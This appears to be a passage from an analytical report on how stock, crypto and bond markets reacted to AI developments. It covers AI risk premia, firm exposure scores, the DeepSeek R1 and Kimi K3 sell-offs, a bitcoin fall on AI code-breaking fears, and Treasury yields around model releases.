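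Shen concludes that companies focused on AI's opportunities earn a negative AI risk premium and companies facing regulatory uncertainty earn a positive one. The study's event returns have the opposite signs. Companies that talked most about AI returned 1.49% more than those that talked least in the ten trading days after ChatGPT's release, but less after Biden's executive order.

The evidence for a negative opportunity premium is decent among small companies. In a regression that gives every company equal weight, more talk of AI opportunities predicts lower returns, with a t-statistic of −4.41. In standard theory, investors accept lower returns from shares that work as insurance. Shares in these companies could do so if the companies gain from AI progress that hurts investors in other ways, such as by threatening their jobs. Investors may also have been too optimistic about small AI companies.

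The positive regulatory premium is much less convincing because Shen infers it mainly from company size. When larger companies count for more, the tenth of companies that talk most about AI return 0.96% a month more than the tenth that talk least. Shen attributes this to regulation, arguing that governments target big, established AI companies. But the direct measure of talk about AI regulation predicts lower returns in the equal-weight regression. That measure also has too many zeros to sort companies into portfolios. Large companies that talk most about AI opportunities also earned 0.60% a month more, though this result is only borderline significant.

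The size of the premium is another reason for doubt. A gap of 0.96% a month is about 12% a year, more than twice the 5% or so that investors might expect for holding shares at all. A simpler explanation is that large AI companies did better between 2009 and 2023 than investors expected. Good surprises raise average returns just as a premium does, and fourteen years is too short to tell the two apart. When Shen used a method designed to account for risks the other tests leave out, most of the premiums were no longer significant.

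### Four kinds of AI risk in the *Wall Street Journal*

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, from September 2026, measures exposure with share prices instead of companies' own words. It starts from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles that mention both AI and risk, published between 2016 and 2025. Software grouped the articles' words into 18 topics. After dropping four that had little to do with AI risk, the study matched the rest to a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. This produced daily measures of news about four kinds of risk:

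- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- social, economic and environmental harm

The study estimated how strongly each share moved with unexpected changes in each measure, then checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns afterwards. Only sensitivity to the misinformation measure reliably predicted higher returns. The most sensitive fifth of shares earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive fifth, after adjusting for known influences on returns such as company size. A second type of test found a significant premium in all 30 versions and in data from before ChatGPT, so the recent AI boom can't fully explain it.

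The "misinformation" measure comes from a single topic that mainly covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, so its name is misleading. Some of its peaks coincide with news about the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments pledged to cooperate on AI safety. Of the measures in this section, it comes closest to tracking news about AI governance.

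The study interprets more of this news as a sign that the rules are becoming clearer, whereas Reyes, like Baker and colleagues, interprets rising counts as a sign of greater uncertainty. Reyes's index therefore treats Biden's executive order as an increase in uncertainty, while the misinformation measure treats it as a decrease. The positive premium depends on the clearer-rules interpretation, because if a surge in governance news were bad for investors, the shares that rose with it would act as insurance and should earn lower returns. An executive order can settle some questions and raise others, so the count alone can't show which interpretation is right. AI-exposed shares fell after Biden's order, which fits the bad-news interpretation somewhat better, though that event study had a weak window.

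The shares' sensitivity to this news also almost disappeared by the month in which the portfolios earned these returns. When the study formed its portfolios, average sensitivity ranged from −0.0450 in the lowest group to 0.0465 in the highest. In the following month, the range was only −0.0025 to 0.0019, about a twentieth as wide. The higher returns may be real, but it's hard to see them as compensation for a risk the shares barely carried by then.

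### Journalists' attention or investors' beliefs

A good test of an index is whether it predicts price changes in the companies most exposed to what it measures. Baker and colleagues tested their original index this way, using options on 5,460 American companies. They estimate that when the index doubles, implied volatility rises about 4% more for a company that gets a quarter of its revenue from the government than for one that gets none. The result held when they allowed companies that depend on government purchases to react differently to the VIX. This is good evidence that the index reflects something investors care about, and it fits the finding that options become more expensive around elections.

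The AI measures have not passed a comparable test. Reyes's raw index mostly measures journalists' attention, and its link to share prices is positive or negative depending on the method. Shen's measure reflects what managers and analysts talk about. The misinformation measure is linked to returns, but changes in it are almost uncorrelated with changes in the VIX or in Baker and colleagues' policy index.

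None of them separates export controls from AI safety law either. Reyes doesn't search for policy words, and Shen combines all regulation. In the *Wall Street Journal* study, an article about chip controls could fall under politics, military technology or computing markets, and so contribute to different measures.

Baker and colleagues create a separate series for each subject by multiplying their volatility tracker by the share of its articles that mention that subject. Their trade-policy series stayed near zero for most of 1985 to 2017, then rose sharply during the trade war with China. A chip-control series could count phrases such as "export controls" and "Entity List", and a safety-law series could count "AI Act" or the names of American bills. Chip controls would still be hard to separate from tariffs in months such as April 2025, when newspapers covered both heavily. If the chip-control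 series measured investors' uncertainty, it should predict the implied volatility of Nvidia and chip-equipment makers better than that of software companies with few sales in China.

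## Which shares rise and fall when AI improves, from ChatGPT onward

A newspaper index reduces AI news to one number for the whole economy, and a stock market index can hide just as much detail. Suppose that after a new model is released, investors expect companies making up a fifth of the market by value to save on wages, and companies making up another fifth to lose customers. If the first group gains 3%, the second loses 3% and other shares don't move, the index stays flat even though investors have revalued two fifths of the market. A long-short portfolio that bought the first group and shorted the second would gain 6%.

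To build such a portfolio, a researcher has to decide which companies are exposed to AI without using how their shares reacted to the news. The researcher can look at the work the companies' employees do, or at how the shares moved in earlier weeks when people were using AI more.

### Scoring companies by their employees' tasks

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) applied the first approach to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used O\*NET, an American database that breaks each occupation into about 22 tasks. For all 19,265 tasks, it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge whether a tool like ChatGPT would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. The possible answers were no, yes already, and yes once developers had built further software around the tool or added image processing.

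The economists combined the task scores into a score for each occupation. They then used millions of public employee profiles, from sites such as LinkedIn, to estimate how many people each listed company employs in each occupation. IBM had the highest exposure score among the largest American companies. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of a later version of the paper, reports an average exposure of 35.4% across the 2,518 companies.

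The long-short portfolio, which bought the most exposed fifth of companies and sold the least exposed fifth, earned about 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Mirova reports a daily return of 0.45%, or 0.35% after adjusting for five common influences on share returns, such as company size. In the original version, Eisfeldt and colleagues found a gap of about 0.4% a day even when comparing companies only within the same industry, so the result doesn't just reflect software companies doing better than airlines.

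A 5% gain is plausible for news of this kind. If a company's wage bill is three times its profit, a permanent saving of less than 2% of wages would raise its profit by 5%, unless competition forced it to pass the saving on to customers.

But other news could also have moved share prices in those two weeks, which included an American inflation report and a Federal Reserve interest-rate decision. Exposed companies tend to have few physical assets and high share prices relative to their assets, and such shares are often sensitive to interest rates. Adjusting for common influences removed about a fifth of the gap, but probably deals with only part of this problem. With Shen's measure of exposure, which is based on earnings calls, the gap was only 1.49% over the ten trading days after the release. Both studies found a gap in the same direction, but both rely on a single event.

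### Which exposed companies gained

Publishing, information and computing companies gained after ChatGPT's release, while finance and transport companies lost. The effect of exposure also varied by industry. In finance, the more exposed companies did much better than the less exposed ones, but in real estate, rental and leasing they did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected new competitors to displace the exposed companies in that sector. In construction and mining, where most work is physical, exposure made no clear difference.

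The gains were larger for companies with more data. According to Mirova, employees who can work with data mattered more than access to it.

The revised study also distinguishes between an occupation's core tasks and its supplemental ones. A company may need fewer people if AI can do the core tasks, whereas the same people may get more done if it can do only the supplemental ones. After ChatGPT's release, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher posted 8% fewer jobs and offered 0.6% lower hourly wages. The effect on postings was 66% stronger, and the effect on wages 97% stronger, when the exposure came from core tasks. This fits the idea that shareholders expected to gain from lower labour costs, but it is not conclusive, because hiring of programmers and other office workers was already slowing as interest rates rose.

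In remarks published by the Atlanta Fed (2026), Schubert separated three things that people often confuse: whether AI could be useful for a job, whether anyone uses it, and how much value it creates. The task scores measure only whether AI could be useful. The share prices also reflect investors' guesses about how much it will be used, how much value it will create, and who will profit.

### AI betas from usage data

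Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *AI Premium*, did not look at jobs at all. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's usage. Each week they measured the growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of active users, and combined the three into one series, the AI factor. They then fitted the following equation to each share's returns over the previous 13 weeks:

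R = a + b·Rm + β·AI + e

This adds one term to the market model. The coefficient β, the share's AI beta, measures how much more the share tends to rise in weeks when AI usage grows unusually fast, after allowing for the market's movements.

The economists sorted American shares into five groups by AI beta and compared the highest group's returns with the lowest group's around model releases from March 2024 to March 2026. They classed 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as "frontier". Another 36 came from companies such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. The table shows the average gap, with t-statistics in brackets. The last column also adjusts for the five common influences on returns and for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising.

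| Trading days around the release | Frontier, market model | Other, market model | Frontier, further adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.089% (2.21) | 0.285% (0.86) | 0.609% (1.62) |
| Release day and day after | 0.675% (1.78) | 0.194% (0.78) | 0.452% (1.53) |
| Release day and next five days | 1.225% (2.12) | 0.705% (1.75) | 0.932% (1.80) |

Under the market model, the frontier gaps in the first and third rows are significant at the 5% level and the one in the second row at the 10% level. For other releases, only the gap over the longest window is significant at the 10% level. However, a rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that none of the differences between frontier and other releases is significant, with t-statistics of 1.4 or less, so these results don't show that investors care about frontier models and ignore the rest.

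After the further adjustments, no frontier gap is significant at the 5% level. The results also depend on the choice of adjustment. With controls for only the market, company size and price relative to book value, the gap in the longest window falls to 0.726%, with a t-statistic of 1.37.

Some windows include other major news. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, so the longest window for that release includes the market's jump after the tariff pause of 9 April.

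### Is the result circular?

The economists estimated AI beta before each release, and it measures how a share moves with usage rather than with other AI shares. This is better than defining exposed shares as those that rose on past AI news, because then finding that exposed shares rise on AI news would mostly show that the same shares kept rising.

Some circularity may remain. Frontier models were released every three or four weeks, so the 13 weeks used to estimate a beta usually include several releases. If usage jumps when a popular model comes out, the beta partly reflects which shares rose around those releases. The later returns are new data, so the same shares may rise again because of a real pattern, but that pattern could be investors buying whatever did well last time rather than carefully judging who benefits from AI. High-beta shares had risen by an average of 13.8% over most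 of the previous year, compared with 3.4% for low-beta shares.

Thirteen weeks is also very little data. If a share had no true exposure to AI and its weekly returns had a standard deviation of 8%, its estimated response to a typical rise in usage growth would often be around 2% in either direction by chance alone. The average responses in the lowest and highest groups were −3.4% and +2.9%. Shares in those groups were also about twice as volatile as shares in the middle group, as we would expect if many of them were there because of noise.

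AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, has the highest average AI beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. Retail is the most positive industry, technology is close to zero on average, and AMD is among the most negative companies. When Borri and colleagues converted the betas into scores for occupations, the scores had almost no correlation with the task scores from the ChatGPT study. So both studies find that "exposed" companies gain from AI progress, but they differ almost completely on which companies are exposed. I would trust the task scores more as a description of a company, because they don't depend on share prices.

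High-beta shares returned 0.604% a week more than low-beta shares, or about 31% a year. When the economists left out weeks with a frontier release, the gap was still 0.343% a week. As with Shen's premium, much of a gap this large probably comes from a run of good surprises rather than compensation for risk. The economists accept that changing expectations may have contributed.

### Why the index and Nvidia barely moved

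Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They mainly studied government bonds, whose yields fell around the releases, but also examined the S&P 500 and Nvidia in the same way. They tracked prices from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and compared the changes with those around 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years.

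Both the index and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around the random dates, apart from brief significant differences early in the window. Andrews and Farboodi also split the releases by whether Metaculus users then moved their forecasts for general AI earlier or later. Neither group showed a clear effect on share prices, so the flat average is not just due to breakthroughs and disappointments cancelling out.

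This is compatible with gains for high-beta shares, most obviously because an index combines winners and losers. Noise is an equally important reason. If the S&P 500 has a daily standard deviation of 1%, its random movement over 60 trading days has a standard deviation of nearly 8%. Averaging 30 separate windows would reduce this to about 1.4%, so an effect smaller than about 3% would probably go unnoticed. For Nvidia, with a daily standard deviation of 3%, the threshold would be about 8%. The real thresholds are higher because many of the windows overlap. A true effect of 1%, about the size of the gaps in the table, would be undetectable in either series.

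Nvidia's share price also rose roughly tenfold over the period, so it rose a lot around the random dates too. The test measures whether it rose faster than usual near a release. Investors could have learned most of what they knew about demand for Nvidia's chips from its earnings reports and cloud companies' spending plans. The share price would then reflect very strong beliefs about AI without moving much when a new model came out.

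News that helps companies that use AI doesn't always help a company that sells chips. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed ones around the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025. Zhao attributes the gain to a freely available model making AI cheaper to adopt. Nvidia fell 17% in one day during the same episode.

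### Bitcoin and the code-breaking scare

A company's shares depend on many things that AI might do. Bitcoin is closer to a bet on one of them, which is whether AI can break the cryptography that protects it. Owners spend their coins using a secret number called a private key. It is easy to calculate the matching public key from the private one, but the reverse is supposed to be practically impossible. If an AI system found a way to do it, thieves could take other people's coins.

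On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and two other American agencies urged organisations to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. According to VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026), they cited both the threat from quantum computers and AI models that can solve hard mathematical problems. The next day, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that a new discovery affected algorithms in current use. Bitcoin fell from about $59,500 on the morning of 3 December to around $41,000 on 5 December.

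Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin recovered from about $41,400 to $44,600, as 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) reported. An event study that used only the companies' statement would show a gain of about 8%, which could be misread as evidence that finding flaws in cryptography is good for bitcoin. The statement was good news only compared with earlier rumours, including a claim spread by the investor Martin Shkreli that OpenAI could make ordinary computers as efficient as quantum ones at the relevant mathematics. Two of OpenAI's research staff denied that claim.

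Measured from Thursday morning, bitcoin had fallen 25% by the time it rebounded. If a successful attack would make bitcoin worthless, and investors had previously ignored the risk, this fall implies a 25% risk-neutral probability of such an attack. A 50% chance of losing half its value would produce the same fall. Investors may well have expected a partial loss, since Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, were in wallets with exposed public keys.

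Forced selling makes even that calculation doubtful. 凤凰网 reported that exchanges closed $4.48 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions within 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets on rising prices. Traders whose bets are closed have to sell, regardless of what they believe about cryptography. Bitcoin had also been falling for months. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) put its loss since early September at more than 40%.

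Other cryptocurrencies are a poor benchmark for bitcoin because many rely on similar cryptography. The CoinDesk 20, an index of large cryptocurrencies, fell about 22% that week, against 25% for bitcoin, so subtracting it would remove most of the effect, as subtracting the chip index did for Nvidia and the H20 ban. A currency designed to resist quantum attacks would be a better comparison. If it held its value while bitcoin fell, investors were probably worried about code-breaking, whereas a similar fall would suggest they were leaving cryptocurrencies in general.

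Even a clean comparison couldn't show whether investors feared an attack by AI alone or one that also needs a quantum computer, which may be years away. Bitcoin's price also depends on whether it can be repaired in time. Kendrick thinks users can solve the problem but will find it harder to coordinate because bitcoin has no central authority.

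## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two similar falls with different causes

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most commentators blamed R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a week earlier. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, and American share indexes fell by almost exactly the same percentages as they had after R1. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, while K3 showed them that the leading AI companies had one more competitor.

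### What each model cost

Both models were close to the best American ones at release. R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, and K3 came third in the overall ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). The two models differed much more in price. AI companies charge developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Date | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running a standard set of tests |
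|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | – |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | $15 | $60 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $3,443 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $5,631 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview. Its weights were open, so anyone could run it on rented chips if DeepSeek raised the price. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, while outside estimates for large American models ranged from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted it, but investors could only react to the claim as they heard it.

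Gordon wrote in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) that K3 promised performance close to Fable 5 "at a fraction of the cost". That is true of the price per token, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete the standard tests. The tests cost 29% less to run with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). On a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. K3 therefore gave investors much less reason than R1 did to think that AI had suddenly become cheap to produce.

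### Equal index falls, different losers

Taboga measured each return from the market's close on the first date to its close on the last.

| | After R1, 24–27 January 2025 | After K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
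| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | none | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | none | −1.8% |

The S&P 500 fell by about the same amount both times, but this is largely a coincidence. Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the index in January 2025, so its 17% fall alone took about 1.1 percentage points off the index. By July 2026, chip companies made up over 20% of the index, according to a strategist quoted in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). If they fell 5.8%, as the Philadelphia index did, they took about 1.2 points off the S&P 500. The January fall is the more unusual one because it happened in a single trading day, while the July fall took two.

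The differences between companies are more useful. In January 2025 the losses fell on companies that supply computing power, while Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, rose slightly. We would expect this if investors thought AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026 the largest percentage losses fell on Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose main business is AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until K3 appeared.

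However, neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was listed in January 2025. Their shares might have fallen just as much after R1 if they had been, so their losses in 2026 can't show that investors worried about competition only the second time. Evidence for a change in pattern has to come from companies that were listed both times, mainly Nvidia, which fell less the second time, and Meta and Amazon, which rose the first time and fell the second.

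Measured in dollars, most of what investors lost in July 2026 was still in chip stocks, whatever the reason. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu was worth HK$515 billion after falling 28.5% on 17 July, which implies a loss of about $26 billion that day. Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion or more at the time, so its 4.6% fall was a loss of at least $175 billion.

### Rival accounts of January 2025

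Investors could have sold Nvidia after R1 for reasons other than lower demand for chips. R1's base model had been trained on H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia made for China before the October 2023 rule, and some observers took its quality as a sign that American export controls had failed. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) suggested that efforts to slow China might even have encouraged innovation. An investor who agreed could have expected Washington either to drop the controls, which would help Nvidia, or to tighten them, which would hurt it. Others argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips because people would use much more of it. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

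Each belief would affect a different set of companies. The last row of the table gives the actual returns on 27 January 2025.

| What investors came to believe | Nvidia | Power companies that supply data centres | Meta (buys chips, gives models away) | Alphabet (sells closed models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will need fewer chips | Falls | Fall | Rises | Unclear |
| Cheaper AI will raise demand for chips | Rises | Rise | Unclear | Unclear |
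| The US will tighten export controls | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| American laboratories have lost their lead | Little change | Little change | Unclear | Falls |
| Actual return | −17.0% | Vistra −28%, Constellation −21% | +1.9% | −4.2% |

Power companies provide the best test. They sell nothing to China, so their losses are hard to explain by fear of tighter export controls but easy to explain if investors expected fewer or smaller data centres. Nvidia's loss also looks too large to come mainly from fear of export controls. Analysts' estimates before the H20 ban took full effect put Nvidia's yearly profit from that chip at about $5 billion to $8 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that profit forever would cost Nvidia at most $80 billion, about a seventh of its $589 billion loss. Alphabet's fall suggests that some investors also worried that American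 laboratories would face more competition.

The gain Zhao found among American companies with high exposure to generative AI doesn't help choose between these accounts. Companies that use AI benefit from a cheaper model whether chip sales rise or fall.

Nvidia's fall also doesn't show that investors rejected the Jevons argument. Total demand for computing is the computing needed per task times the number of tasks. If R1's methods cut the computing per task to a tenth, the number of tasks would have to rise tenfold to keep demand the same. If it rose only 8.3-fold, demand would fall by 17%. Investors could therefore have expected a huge increase in the use of AI and still thought Nvidia was worth 17% less.

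### The week between release and fall

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, a public holiday in the United States. Nvidia's shares rose about 4% over the four trading days that week. An event study that used the release date and the following day would have missed Nvidia's later fall, the largest one-day loss in history.

In between, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, on 21 January, and Meta said on 24 January that it would spend up to $65 billion that year. Both announcements were good news for Nvidia and may have hidden an early reaction to R1. Meanwhile, outside experts were publishing their own assessments of the model. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

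DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million cost figure well before the fall, on 27 December, in its report on the base model, and R1's price had been public since the day of its release. Investors may have needed a week to find the figures and decide whether to trust them. Or they may have sold because they saw that everyone else had started paying attention, in which case the timing of the fall reflects when a belief spread more than when the evidence for it appeared.

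The delay also makes the reaction harder to measure. Taboga took the window from market commentary, and commentators write most about days when prices move a lot, so a window chosen this way will nearly always contain a large return. A 17% fall is far too big to be an ordinary bad day for Nvidia, but the measured loss depends on where the window ends. Nvidia rose 8.9% on 28 January, so including that day cuts the loss to 9.6%.

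### A forecast that proved wrong

Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. Weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their usage still grew almost fortyfold. Part of this growth reflects more developers choosing OpenRouter.

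Taboga describes the rise in chip demand as the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody knows what Nvidia would have sold without R1. If AI had stayed as expensive to run as in 2024 and companies had wanted it just as much, Nvidia might have sold even more chips.

An investor who sold Nvidia on 27 January because of R1 believed that day that the company was worth less. Nvidia's later revenue is evidence about whether that belief was right, but it doesn't show whether investors feared lower demand at the time. It is also a weak test of whether the belief was reasonable. A 17% fall is consistent with investors seeing a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would lose half its value. On that view, the most likely outcome was that nothing bad would happen, and that is what followed.

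### The other news of July 2026

K3 came out during a sell-off. AI shares had been falling for weeks because investors worried that prices had risen too far, the Associated Press reported in WPLG's *Slumping AI stocks drag Wall Street lower* (2026). On the morning of 16 July in Asia, before anyone had seen K3, shares in the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix were down 12%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股人工智能概念股走低 智谱跌超7%* (2026).

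The two days also brought a lot of unrelated news:

- The United States and Iran extended a week of airstrikes, and oil rose above $85 a barrel. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) links this to new fears of inflation.
- Alphabet fell nearly 4.5% on 16 July after reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). That is about two thirds of its loss in the table.
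- Companies were reporting earnings. Netflix fell 7.3% on 17 July after a cautious forecast, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) reported.

For these reasons, Taboga calls the returns descriptive and does not estimate how much of them K3 caused. K3's effect could even have been larger than these declines, because good news may have offset some of the losses. TSMC's shares, for example, fell 7% in Taiwan on 17 July even though the company had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly profit.

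Taboga's 35.1% loss for Zhipu includes a full day of Hong Kong trading before K3 was announced, because the window starts with the close on 15 July. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) places Moonshot's announcement on the morning of 16 July in the United States, when the Hong Kong exchange had already closed for the day. TechWeb gives Zhipu's loss on 17 July as 28.5%, which implies that the stock had already lost about 9% on the 16th. Unless the news had leaked, the reaction to K3 was at most 28.5% for Zhipu and 15.6% for MiniMax over the first day.

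Even the smaller figure comes from an extremely volatile share. Zhipu had fallen 9.3% in early trading on 14 July, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走弱 智谱跌超9%* (2026). Early investors had also become free to sell on 8 July, which roughly tripled the number of shares available to trade, as FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* had warned. But even if Zhipu's daily returns had a standard deviation of 8%, which would be very high, a fall of 28.5% would be more than three times that, and K3 is the obvious cause.

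The fall was probably so large because Zhipu's share price depended almost entirely on expectations about its future. The company was at times worth over $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was only $106 million (Fortune, 2026). That valuation makes sense only if Zhipu stays among the leading AI companies for years. Goldman Sachs, quoted in The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, blamed the fall on doubts about how long any Chinese laboratory could keep its lead and on unstable prices for AI models.

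K3's early arrival added to the surprise. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months. If investors shared that view, the fall reflects the cost of facing a strong competitor six months sooner, plus any change in how fast they expected Chinese laboratories to improve after that.

### Competition or cheaper chips again?

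Taboga's account of K3 relies partly on the fact that shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi barely fell, even though all three companies publish open-weight models. Taboga thinks they are safer because they also own cloud services, apps and devices through which they can make money from AI. Publishing a model doesn't give a competitor any of these. Days after the release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted K3.

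But there are two simpler explanations. AI models are a small part of these companies, so if a laboratory made up 4% of Alibaba's value and lost 28% of its own, Alibaba would lose only about 1%. Alibaba and Tencent also own stakes in Moonshot, as Gordon notes, and K3's success made those stakes more valuable. A better test would be a company that earns most of its money from AI models and also has strong distribution, but no such company seems to have been publicly traded.

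Some investors did see K3 as a threat to chip demand. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, says investors feared that cheaper Chinese models would reduce purchases of expensive processors. On Monday 20 July, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4%, which *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributes to hopes that competition between AI companies would increase spending on computing. Investors could hold both beliefs if they expected Chinese laboratories to buy Chinese chips, but we would also see these price moves if US chip shares were falling for other reasons.

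The share prices of American power companies could again help distinguish between these explanations. If investors feared that K3 would reduce demand for computing, these shares should have fallen along with Nvidia's, as they did after R1. If investors expected only more competition between laboratories, they had little reason to sell shares in power companies.

### Futures on companies without shares

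Fear of competition should show most clearly in the share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company was listed in July 2026. Cryptocurrency exchanges offered futures that let people bet on what each company would be worth once it listed. The OpenAI futures fell 5.0% and the Anthropic futures fell 1.8%, much less than Zhipu's shares.

A future on a listed company stays close to the share price because traders can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this when the shares aren't on sale, so the future's price can differ from what the company's owners think it is worth. The contracts may have few traders, and those traders may think differently from the funds that own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the contract's terms, its price might also fall because traders expect a later listing. Without knowing how much the contracts usually move in a day, we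 can't tell whether the 3.2-point gap between the two companies is meaningful.

Another estimate shows how uncertain these values are. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said K3 had wiped $314 billion from valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if both had fallen by 5%, a loss that large would imply a combined starting value of over $6 trillion, which seems far too high. The estimate must come from a different market or a longer period, or one of the figures is wrong.

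Shares in the laboratories' investors offer another, weaker way to estimate how the laboratories' value changed. SoftBank, which many investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9% on 17 July, when the Japanese market fell 4%. If SoftBank usually moves twice as much as the market, the market would account for 8 percentage points of that fall, leaving only about 1 point for OpenAI and everything else. Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, fell just 0.5% over the two days. If the stake made up 5% of Microsoft's value, a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would lower Microsoft's share price by only 0.25%, which is too little to detect.

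## Treasury yields around AI model releases

Government bonds are more useful than shares for judging whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. A US Treasury bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, regardless of how many chips Nvidia sells or which lab has the best model. If its price moves because of a new AI model, investors must have changed their expectations for something broader, such as economic growth, inflation or the government's finances.

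A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. The prices of long-term bonds are sensitive to small changes in yield. A bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years costs $26.70 at a yield of 4.5% and $27.48 at 4.4%, so a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by almost 3%.

In standard economic theory, news of faster AI progress should raise long-term yields. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save now, so they lend only at higher interest rates. People who fear that AI will wipe out humanity also have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields instead fell around the releases of new AI models.

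### Thirty release dates

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi used the same 30 release dates as in their tests of share prices. The releases came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories whose models were most often near the top of the LMArena ranking. OpenAI had a model in the top five in every ranking they checked and xAI in 47% of them, while no laboratory outside these four reached 6%.

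The list covers 31 models, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, to GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025.

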